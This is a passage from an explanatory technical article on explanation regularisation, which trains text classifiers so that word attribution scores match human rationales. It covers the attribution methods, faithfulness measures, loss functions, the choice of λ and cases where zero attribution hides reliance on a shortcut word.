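# Training language models on word attribution scores

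## What attribution scores are and why people train on them

An attribution score estimates how much a word in a text contributed to a language model's output. Researchers developed these scores to inspect trained models. Some now also use them in training, a practice called explanation regularisation. They add a penalty when the scores disagree with people's choice of which words should matter, hoping the model will learn to base its answers on those words.

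Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Many of the training reviews are of films by a director called Smith, and nearly all of those reviews are negative, so the classifier learns to label any review that names Smith as negative. This works well on reviews from the same source, so accuracy on them doesn't reveal the problem, but the classifier mislabels a review that praises Smith's next film. Smith's name is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it.

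Shortcuts of this kind turn up in practice. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a medical case in which a system trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Using the rule to decide who needs care would have endangered those patients. The developers caught the mistake because the system consisted of readable rules. A neural network has no such rules to read, and attribution scores are one attempt at a substitute.

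### Six ways to score a word

A neural text classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic turn these lists into one number per label, called a logit, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest logit. Here, $S$ is the logit of the label "negative" and $e_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of word $i$. The gradient of $S$ measures how fast $S$ would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Each method below assigns a score $a_i$ to each word $i$ in a sentence such as "Smith's new film is dull".

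The simplest is the **input gradient**, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted from computer vision. They approximated the classifier by a straight-line function around the given input and took the steepness of each slope as a measure of importance. That yields a score for every number in the embedding, and, as *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, a score for the whole word requires some rule for combining them. Adding up the absolute values is one such rule:

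$$a_i = \sum_d \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{i,d}}\right|$$

A high score for "Smith" means a small shift in its embedding would change the logit a lot. The score does not indicate whether the word raised or lowered the logit.

**Input×Gradient** multiplies each slope by the input value before adding up:

$$a_i = \sum_d e_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{i,d}}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The scores now have a sign, so a word can count for or against the label.

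Both methods take the slope at a single point, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a one-variable example how this goes wrong. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, although nothing else could have produced the output. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, starts from a neutral baseline $e'$ (for text, an embedding of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the slopes along the way:

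$$a_i = \sum_d (e_{i,d}-e'_{i,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

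Scores can add up correctly and still divide the credit differently. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

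**Attention weights** come from inside the model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer updates the vector at each position by mixing in vectors from other positions, and the attention weights set the proportions. Many classifiers take their answer from a summary token at position 0. A natural score for a word is therefore the weight $A$ that the summary token places on it in the last layer $L$, averaged over the $H$ parallel sets of weights, called heads:

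$$a_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(L,h)}_{0,i}$$

The scores take no extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. But by the last layer, the vector at the position of "dull" also holds information from other words. Earlier layers may have copied information about Smith into it.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed **attention rollout** to trace the weights back to the actual words. Each position also keeps its own previous vector through a so-called residual connection, so they mix every layer's attention matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the layers together:

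$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad a_i = R_{0,i}$$

They tried this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" symbol and measured the effect on the probability of the correct class. Over 2,000 test sentences, the average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout also leaves out everything the model does to the vectors besides mixing them, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of the flow through attention, not an exact account of how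 the model's internal states change.

**Occlusion** is the most direct method: delete the word, run the model again, and see what changes.

$$a_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored words in film-review sentences by erasing each one and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words scored below zero, such as "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing it made the model better at recognising the sentence as negative.

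Occlusion requires a separate run of the model for each word, and it underrates words that have the same effect. If "Smith" and "dull" are each enough for a negative label, deleting either one changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that when a test alters the input, the output may drop only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

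The difference among these methods that matters most for training is whether they are local or global. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, define local methods as those that use a single layer and global methods as those that follow influence through all or most of the model. Last-layer attention is local, and the other five are global. A penalty on last-layer attention acts directly on that layer's weights but does little to stop the layers below from passing Smith's name upwards.

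The literature also uses "local" and "global" in other senses. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls a method local if it describes tiny changes around the input and global if it compares the input with a baseline. *Robust Explainability* (2021) uses "local" for explanations of one decision and "global" for explanations of the model as a whole.

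### Plausible scores and faithful scores

Someone has to decide which words are right before we can say that the classifier uses the wrong one. A human rationale is the set of input words chosen as the proper grounds for the answer, either by a person or with a word list. For "Smith's new film is dull", it would include "dull" but not "Smith".

Rationales are less clear-cut in longer texts. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had four people highlight the phrases that justified a review's verdict. The least thorough annotator marked about 5 phrases per review, and the most thorough marked about 11. Nine in ten of the least thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with one the most thorough had marked, but only four in ten of the most thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with one the least thorough had marked.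 The two mostly agreed on the strongest evidence and differed over how much else to include, so a word outside a rationale may still be a proper reason for the verdict.

A model's reliance on a word is how much its output changes when someone removes or replaces that word. We can measure this from the model's behaviour, without an attribution method. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "Smith's new film is dull" a 95% probability of being negative. Replacing "dull" with "charming" only lowers the probability to 93%, but replacing "Smith" with "Jones" lowers it to 40%. The classifier relies on "Smith" and hardly at all on "dull".

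Now suppose that last-layer attention puts 70% of its weight on "dull" and 5% on "Smith". Anyone who compares these scores with the human rationale will wrongly accept them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in this field usually means how well the scores agree with a human rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the output. The attention scores here are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst combination when the stakes are high, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

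Scores can also fail on both counts even when the model works correctly. In 2015, Li and colleagues used input gradients to score the words in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" for a simple recurrent network, an older type of language model. The scores emphasised the second clause and gave no weight to the first. But the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative. It labelled the second clause alone positive, so it must have relied on "I hate the movie" to label the full sentence. Training on those scores would have penalised a model that already used the right words.

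Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that agreement with human judgement cannot be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Explanation regularisation pushes the scores towards human rationales, so close agreement after training is expected whether or not the model has changed which words it relies on.

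Two common measures test faithfulness without human labels, but they can disagree. Both start from the set $R$ of highest-scoring words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when $R$ is deleted, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only $R$ is kept, and should be small. If "Smith" and "dull" are each enough for a negative label, then $R$ = {"dull"} has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them needs to be justified by the setting where the explanation will be used.

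*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a further difficulty with large general-purpose models, which may ignore the input and answer from what they already know, or respond to a mangled text with a refusal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The question about Smith is narrower and easier, because swapping that name for another tests whether the model relies on it, without any general theory of explanation.

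### The inference, and where it came from

The case for training on attribution scores assumes that explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) states that if they do, making the explanations match what experts know should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. Ross's 2018 thesis repeats this statement and defines explanation regularisation as optimising a model jointly to predict correctly and to explain its predictions well.

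The weak point is the premise that the scores are faithful, which must still hold after training has changed the model. Training can lower the penalty by making the classifier stop relying on "Smith", but it can also change the scores while the classifier relies on the name as before. A method that tracks reliance well in ordinary classifiers may therefore track it badly in one that has been optimised against that method.

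Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deleting features such as the name from the data, because human annotations can be imprecise and a feature may be irrelevant in one example but relevant in another. They also want to avoid writing rules, field by field, for producing sensible altered inputs.

The idea of learning from rationales is older than the neural version, and in its first form the premise was safe. Zaidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that in their case simply added up one weight per word. From each review $x$ they made contrast versions $v$, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the verdict on the contrast. For a positive review and weights $w$, the condition was

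$$w\cdot x - w\cdot v \ge \mu,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the required drop. With the largest training set, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The left-hand side of the condition is exactly the occlusion score of the deleted phrase. In a model that only adds up weights, Input×Gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same number, so a constraint on the explanation is a constraint on behaviour. Deep networks offer no such guarantee.

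Zaidan and Eisner followed with *Modeling Annotators* (2008), which presented a probabilistic model of how annotators choose what to highlight. According to the survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), Zhang and co-authors claimed in 2016 to be the first to bring rationales into neural text classifiers. Training on attribution scores also grew out of a general-purpose technique. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that penalising the size of a network's input gradients could improve its performance on new data. Ross and colleagues combined the two ideas by penalising the gradient only at inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. Later work extended the approach to other attribution methods, including attention and Input×Gradient.

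Whether any of this fixes the Smith classifier depends on three questions. The first is whether the guided scores changed, which are the scores from the attribution method used in training. Ferreira and colleagues regard such a change as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model has shifted to other words. The second is whether reliance changed, so that swapping "Smith" for "Jones" no longer changes the prediction. The third is whether accuracy changed, both on reviews from the same source and on reviews from elsewhere.

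Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to Smith, since a gradient penalty applied to every input, relevant or not, can help on its own. Accuracy can also fall when the training has worked as intended. If the director's films in the test set are as bad as the earlier ones, a classifier that ignores the name loses useful information.

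## How the explanation loss works, step by step

Explanation regularisation leaves the design of the classifier alone and changes only the quantity that training minimises. In ordinary training, that quantity is the task loss. For text classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, write the new objective as the task loss plus a weighted explanation loss:

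$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \Phi\big(r,\,t\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $r$ for the attribution scores of the words in a text, and $t$ for the target scores, which come from the human rationale. The comparison function $\Phi$ turns the mismatch between $r$ and $t$ into one number, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that number counts in the loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. The rationales are needed only during training, and afterwards the classifier takes only plain text as input.

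### One training step

Suppose the next training example is "Smith's new film is dull", labeled "negative", and an annotator has marked "Smith" as a word to ignore. If the attribution scores are input gradients, a training step goes as follows.

1. The model reads the sentence and computes its logits. The probability of "negative" gives the task loss.
2. The software differentiates the logit for "negative" with respect to the word embeddings, and combines the slopes for each word into a score.
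3. The target score for "Smith" is zero, so the explanation loss is the square of its actual score.
4. The software adds the two losses, differentiates the sum with respect to the weights, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the sum.

Many models split rare words into pieces, whereas people mark whole words. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore merge the scores of the pieces before comparing them with the rationale. They also apply the explanation loss only to posts labeled "detrimental" and train on the rest with the task loss alone.

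Unlike ordinary training, step 4 requires differentiating a derivative, because the score is itself a derivative and we need to find how the weights affect it. This is called double backpropagation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains how software does it. The software records the first backward pass (the calculation of the slopes) as a computation, then runs a second backward pass through that record. It never has to write out the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be far too large. If the programmer forgets to keep the record, the score enters the loss as a fixed number, so the penalty has no effect on how the weights are updated.

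A network with two weights shows what the second pass computes. The network multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $u$, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by a weight $v$. When $ux$ is positive, the slope of the output with respect to $x$ is $uv$, and the squared penalty is $u^2v^2$. The penalty's derivative is $2uv^2$ with respect to $u$ and $2u^2v$ with respect to $v$, so the correction changes both weights on the path from the word to the output. When $ux$ is negative, the slope is zero, and so are the penalty and its derivatives. This is true even if a slightly different input would make $ux$ positive, which is one reason to use penalties that cover a neighbourhood of each input.

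An explanation loss on attention weights does not require a second differentiation, because an ordinary backward pass can reach them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes this approach for BERT-like models, with a second loss term that trains the attention weights to match a mask of the rationale words.

### A worked example with two words

Take a classifier that looks at only two words. Let $x_1 = 1$ if a review contains "terrible" and $x_2 = 1$ if it contains "Smith". The logit for "negative" is

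$$s = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2,$$

and the probability of "negative" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The review contains both words, its label is "negative", and both weights start at 1. So $s = 2$ and $p = 0.88$.

The gradient of $s$ with respect to $x_2$ is $b$, so the squared-gradient penalty on "Smith" is $\lambda b^2$. The total loss for this review is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big) + \lambda b^2.$$

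With $\lambda = 1$, its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -(1-p) = -0.12, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = -(1-p) + 2\lambda b = -0.12 + 2 = 1.88.$$

A step of size 0.5 subtracts half of each derivative from its weight:

$$a \to 1 + 0.06 = 1.06, \qquad b \to 1 - 0.94 = 0.06.$$

The task loss raises both weights by the same amount, because each word helps to predict the label. The penalty affects only $b$, and lowers it by more than the task loss raises it. Deleting "Smith" lowered the logit by 1 before the step and lowers it by 0.06 after.

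The step also lowers the probability of the correct answer, "negative", from 88% to 75%, which raises the task loss from 0.13 to 0.28. Later steps compensate by raising $a$, but they do not bring $b$ to exactly zero. The second step brings $b$ back up to 0.12, and the third lowers it to 0.11, after which it shrinks slowly as $a$ grows. The task loss keeps pushing $b$ up as long as $p$ is below 1, and the penalty only counteracts that push.

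This model only adds up weights, like the classifier of Zaidan and colleagues, so the attribution score and the reliance are the same number. The slope for "Smith" is $b$, and deleting "Smith" changes the logit by $b$, so training cannot lower the penalty without lowering the reliance. Fel and colleagues prove a more general result for directions in a model's internal activations instead of words. If the output is a linear function of fixed inputs, then penalties on the gradient, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients and deletion are all positive multiples of the same squared weight. They all lead to the same solutions, provided that at least one best solution to the task does not use the unwanted feature.

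Even in the linear case, the penalty depends on which output the software differentiates. Fel and colleagues show that, for a squared-error task loss, a penalty on the gradient of the task loss itself vanishes whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if it relies only on the shortcut. They count the penalty of Ross and colleagues as one of this kind, but its published formula uses the gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes, which is $b(1-2p)$ in the two-word example. The square of this gradient approaches $b^2$ as the classifier becomes certain, so the penalty does not vanish there. It vanishes at $p = 0.5$, where the classifier is undecided.

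### What it costs

Input×Gradient requires one extra backward pass per example, so Joshi and colleagues prefer it to gradient methods that need several. The final backward pass also takes more computation because it has to run through the record of the extra pass, which takes up memory.

In *GradMem*, Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory needed to differentiate twice through attention. They used the same operation for a different purpose, a model that stores a text by taking gradient steps while it reads. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the backward computation took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 gigabytes of memory. Specially written code reduced this to about 600 milliseconds and 30 gigabytes. On shorter texts the standard code was the most practical choice, so time and memory are much less of a concern for a classifier of single sentences.

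When the loss covers only one word, training can avoid the second backward pass. Fel and colleagues point out that software can compute the slope in a single chosen direction during a forward pass, and a word's Input×Gradient score is the slope in the direction of that word's embedding. But each word requires its own forward pass, whereas one backward pass scores every word in the text, so this method saves no computation when the loss covers a whole sentence.

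Integrated gradients multiplies the computation because it needs gradients at many points. Qureshi and colleagues use 15 points, so each example requires 15 gradient calculations, all of which feed into the final backward pass. Liu and Avci (2019) still trained on integrated gradients in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* and called the method lightweight, but few others have followed them.

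Occlusion avoids double differentiation, but scoring every word of a 100-word review takes 101 forward passes, and the final backward pass goes through all of them. Suppressing only "Smith" takes just one extra forward pass, so the usual objection that occlusion needs too much computation is weaker for a short list of unwanted words.

A related method, LIME, runs the classifier on many copies of the text with different words masked and fits a simple linear model to the results. When Ross and colleagues timed both methods on newsgroup posts using a laptop, one explanation took 2.59 seconds with LIME and about half a millisecond with gradients. Training requires new scores at every step because the model keeps changing. The film-review set that Ferreira and colleagues train on has 6,920 sentences, so 25 passes through it would require 173,000 explanations. At the laptop's speeds, these would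 take about five days with LIME and a minute and a half with gradients. Qureshi and colleagues include LIME in their training comparison, but cap it at 128 masked copies per text.

Another way to reduce the computation is to train a second network to produce the scores. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) argue in *REFER* that attribution algorithms are hard to optimise as well as computationally demanding. Their extractor network learns to pick out the words that people highlighted, and the classifier then works from those picks. Extra loss terms favour picks that let the classifier reach the right answer from the chosen words alone, and picks where removing them makes it do worse. Without these terms, the extractor could learn to copy the human highlights without its scores reflecting how the classifier behaves. Each word is either picked or not, so this step has no useful gradient, and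 training relies on an estimate of one.

### Suppressing words or encouraging them

Ross and colleagues only suppress. Their annotators fill in a mask $A$, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and the explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^2,$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$. Features without a mark add nothing, and neither do examples that nobody has annotated.

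They also considered the opposite approach, increasing the gradients of relevant features, but gave two reasons against it. First, when an input is far from the boundary between two labels, even the relevant words should have small gradients, because the classifier is sure of its answer and a slight change would make no difference. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant one should be zero everywhere.

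Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compare six methods for correcting image classifiers. Four penalise wrong reasons, one rewards right ones, and one adds altered examples to the training data. The researchers expect people to find it easier to say what is wrong than what is right. They also warn that rewarding the right features does not necessarily stop a model from also using a shortcut. For example, a classifier with a high score for "dull" may still have a high score for "Smith".

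That warning matters less when the scores must add up to 1, as attention weights do. Raising the score for "dull" then lowers the scores of other words. The drawback is that this suppresses every unmarked word, including ones that an annotator didn't bother to mark.

The marks can come from a word list applied to the whole dataset or from reading each example. Joshi and colleagues call these task-level and instance-level rationales. For sentiment, they use two published dictionaries of emotional words, AFINN and SenticNet, while Liu and Avci use lists of identity terms and toxic terms. Lists take little effort and suit a shortcut such as a director's name, which is irrelevant wherever it appears, but they don't account for context. A list that contains "dull" also marks it in "never dull", where the word alone suggests the wrong sentiment. Marking each example separately can cover the whole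 phrase, but someone has to read every text.

### Comparing the scores with the target

Annotators usually mark words with ones and zeros, which the attribution scores may not be able to match. If an annotator marks two words, the raw target is a score of 1 for each. Attention weights sum to 1, so they can't match this target, and the explanation loss can't reach zero. Ferreira and colleagues therefore divide the target by the number of marked words when they train on last-layer attention or attention rollout, so two marked words each get a target of 0.5. They keep the ones and zeros for Input×Gradient, whose scores have no fixed total.

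Four examples show the range of comparison functions. As before, the text has $n$ words, and word $i$ has score $r_i$ and target $t_i$.

$$\Phi_{\text{squared}} = \frac1n\sum_i (r_i - t_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \Phi_{\text{absolute}} = \frac1n\sum_i |r_i - t_i|$$

$$\Phi_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{r_i} \qquad\qquad \Phi_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i\ \text{marked}} \left(\min\left(\frac{r_i}{\max_{j\ \text{unmarked}} r_j} - 1,\; 0\right)\right)^2$$

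Squared error and absolute error are both zero only if every score equals its target. But the gradient of squared error shrinks as a score nears its target, so small scores on unwanted words tend to remain. With absolute error, the gradient stays the same size, so training keeps reducing small errors but is more likely to leave a few large ones.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It requires positive scores that sum to 1. Unmarked words have a target of zero and drop out of the formula, so their scores affect the loss only by using up part of the total. Without a fixed total, the model could lower this loss by raising every score, including the one for "Smith". A marked word with a score near zero makes the loss extremely large.

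The order loss requires only that every marked word score higher than the highest-scoring unmarked word. Once the ranking is right, the loss is zero, whatever the sizes of the scores. Joshi and colleagues suggest it for noisy rationales, in which some marked words don't really matter. They also suspect it may be too lax, since marked words can satisfy it by scoring barely higher than the rest. The scores have to be positive here too, or the ratio is meaningless.

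Suppose an annotator marks "slow" and "dull" in "Smith made a slow, dull film", so the normalised target is 0.5 for each of those words and 0 for the other four. Three classifiers give "made", "a" and "film" scores of zero and divide the total among "Smith", "slow" and "dull" as follows:

| | Smith 0.20, slow 0.30, dull 0.50 | Smith 0.30, slow 0.20, dull 0.50 | Smith 0.02, slow 0.03, dull 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
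| Squared error | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Absolute error | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.157 |
| KL divergence | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| Order loss | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Squared score of "Smith" only | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.0004 |

Going by these scores, the classifier in the last column has almost stopped using the shortcut. It still has the highest squared error, absolute error and KL divergence of the three, because it gives "dull" a higher score than "slow" while the target gives them equal shares. Joshi and colleagues observe that words with the same mark are unlikely to be equally important. A loss based on equal shares therefore penalises differences that the annotator never meant to rule out, and it can rise even as the classifier relies less on the shortcut. Penalising only the score of "Smith" avoids this, but someone must know in advance that "Smith" is the problem.

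### Choosing λ

There is no natural scale for $\lambda$, because the size of the explanation loss depends on the units of the scores. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000 in most of their experiments, while Ferreira and colleagues choose among 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, but these values cannot be compared. Suppose the two-word classifier recorded the presence of "Smith" as 10 instead of 1 and had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. It would make the same predictions, but the squared-gradient penalty would be a hundred times smaller.

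Researchers usually set such a number by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Qureshi and colleagues try nine values from 0.001 to 10 and select by F1, a measure of classification performance. Ferreira and colleagues select by cross-entropy. Selecting by performance on held-out data is risky when the aim is to remove a shortcut, because those data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data. The selection therefore favours a $\lambda$ too small to make the classifier ignore Smith's name.

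Ross and colleagues recognised this and proposed raising $\lambda$ until the task loss and the weighted explanation loss are roughly equal. In their experiment, this was also where test accuracy was highest, and missing the balance by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger $\lambda$, the task loss became negligible and the model did no better than guessing. The evidence for this rule of thumb comes from data with a deliberately planted shortcut, but the rule doesn't rely on held-out accuracy.

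Ferreira and colleagues measured how much explanation loss remains when $\lambda$ is selected in the usual way. They first trained models on the explanation loss alone to find out how low it could go. They then compared this minimum with the loss after joint training, where the selected $\lambda$ was 1.0 for all three attribution methods. The last column of the table is for the constrained method described below. All figures are for held-out film-review sentences. Figures within a row are comparable, but those for Input×Gradient are not comparable with those for the other two methods, because the targets differ.

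| Guided attribution | Explanation loss alone | Joint training | Training with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Attention rollout | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.349 | 0.432 | 0.358 |

With attention rollout, joint training left the explanation loss at twice its floor. When Ferreira and colleagues raised $\lambda$ as far as 100, the explanation loss fell to its floor for both attention and rollout, but the cross-entropy rose, more so for rollout. The selection procedure is therefore only part of the reason for the gap. The two losses also conflict, and selecting on task performance alone favours a low cross-entropy over a low explanation loss. A weak result from joint training may mean only that the explanation loss was never low.

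### Setting a ceiling instead

The alternative is to decide how much explanation loss is acceptable and let training find the weight:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le c.$$

Gradient descent can't apply a hard limit like this directly. Ferreira and colleagues use a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

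$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) - c\big).$$

Training alternates between updating the model's weights to lower the whole expression and updating $\lambda$ to raise it. While the explanation loss is above the ceiling, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ grows, which makes the penalty heavier. Once the explanation loss drops below the ceiling, $\lambda$ shrinks and the task loss regains influence relative to the penalty. In the two-word example, a ceiling of 0.01 on $b^2$ would require $b$ to end up between −0.1 and 0.1, however useful the name was for predicting the label. With a fixed $\lambda$, $b$ could end up outside that range because, as Fel and colleagues note, a penalty of finite strength need not enforce the limit exactly.

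The ceiling has to be achievable, so Ferreira and colleagues derive it from models trained on the explanation loss alone. They average the lowest loss from each of three runs, then set the ceiling at about 1.5 times that average for the training data and at the average itself for the validation data. They still use cross-entropy to choose the remaining settings, such as how fast $\lambda$ may change, but no longer to decide how much the explanation loss counts.

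As the table shows, this brings all three attribution methods close to their floors, making it a fairer test of the idea behind explanation regularisation. If a model's reliance still does not change, the reason cannot be that $\lambda$ was set too low. The method can also worsen task performance, because the task loss may rise as far as needed to meet the ceiling. Ferreira and colleagues found that classification got worse with the two global methods.

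## Theory: when changing an attribution changes behaviour

Suppose training brings the explanation loss down to zero, so "Smith" now has an attribution score of zero. The classifier may still depend on the name, because the axioms behind attribution methods mostly guarantee only that ignored features score zero. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists an axiom for integrated gradients that requires a zero score for any feature the output doesn't depend on. A feature that the output does depend on may also score zero, unless it is the only difference between the input and the baseline.

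In a model that only adds up weights, a zero gradient means zero reliance. In a deep network, either can be zero without the other, as functions of one or two words can show. As before, let $x_1 = 1$ if a review contains "terrible" and $x_2 = 1$ if it contains "Smith", and let each be 0 otherwise.

### Flat spots

Let the logit for "negative" contain the term

$$4\,g(x_2), \qquad g(t) = t^2(3-2t).$$

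The function $g$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and its slope, $g'(t) = 6t(1-t)$, is zero at both ends. At $x_2 = 1$ the gradient for "Smith" is therefore zero, and so is Input×Gradient. This fully satisfies the penalty, but deleting the name still lowers the logit by 4. If nothing else in the review affects the logit, the probability of "negative" falls from 98% to 50%.

More training won't fix this. If we replace the 4 with a trainable weight $w$, the penalty is $(w\,g'(1))^2$, which is zero for every $w$. Only the task loss acts on $w$, and it raises $w$ for as long as the name helps to predict the label. Integrated gradients does better here and gives the name its full effect:

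$$\int_0^1 4\cdot 6t(1-t)\,dt = 4.$$

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced a flat spot by ordinary training. They trained a three-layer network to classify points in a plane and penalised the gradient along the vertical axis, which the network was supposed to ignore. The boundary between the classes ran almost vertically at every training point, as intended, but it curved between the points, so the prediction still depended on height. Strong weight decay, which penalises the size of all the weights, straightened the boundary.

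They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions used in regression. Even when the slope is exactly zero at every training point, their lower bound on how far the output moves shrinks only if the functions are made smoother. Smoothing a neural network this way affects every feature, so it also weakens the response to words like "terrible".

Flat spots also arise without any S-shaped term if the scores use the probability instead of the logit. In the classifier that adds up weights, the slope of $p$ with respect to $x_2$ is $b\,p(1-p)$. With $b = 10$ and no other evidence, $p$ is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.0005, although deleting the name brings $p$ down to 0.5. The classifier can therefore keep the penalty low by giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Ross found that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice.

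The opposite error is also possible, where a gradient penalty penalises a classifier for relying on a word that hardly affects it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add a small, rapidly oscillating term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to a classifier's loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, this term changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

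### Interactions

Suppose the logit is $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when "terrible" and "Smith" are present and 0 when they are deleted. The words then raise the logit only when both are present. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$, and so does the slope with respect to each. The average slope is ½, so integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½. But deleting either word takes the logit from 1 to 0. The two deletion effects therefore add up to 2, whereas the scores must add up to the total change in the logit, which is 1.

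Half the true effect is still something for a penalty to work on. A slightly different function leaves nothing:

$$8x_1x_2 - 4x_2.$$

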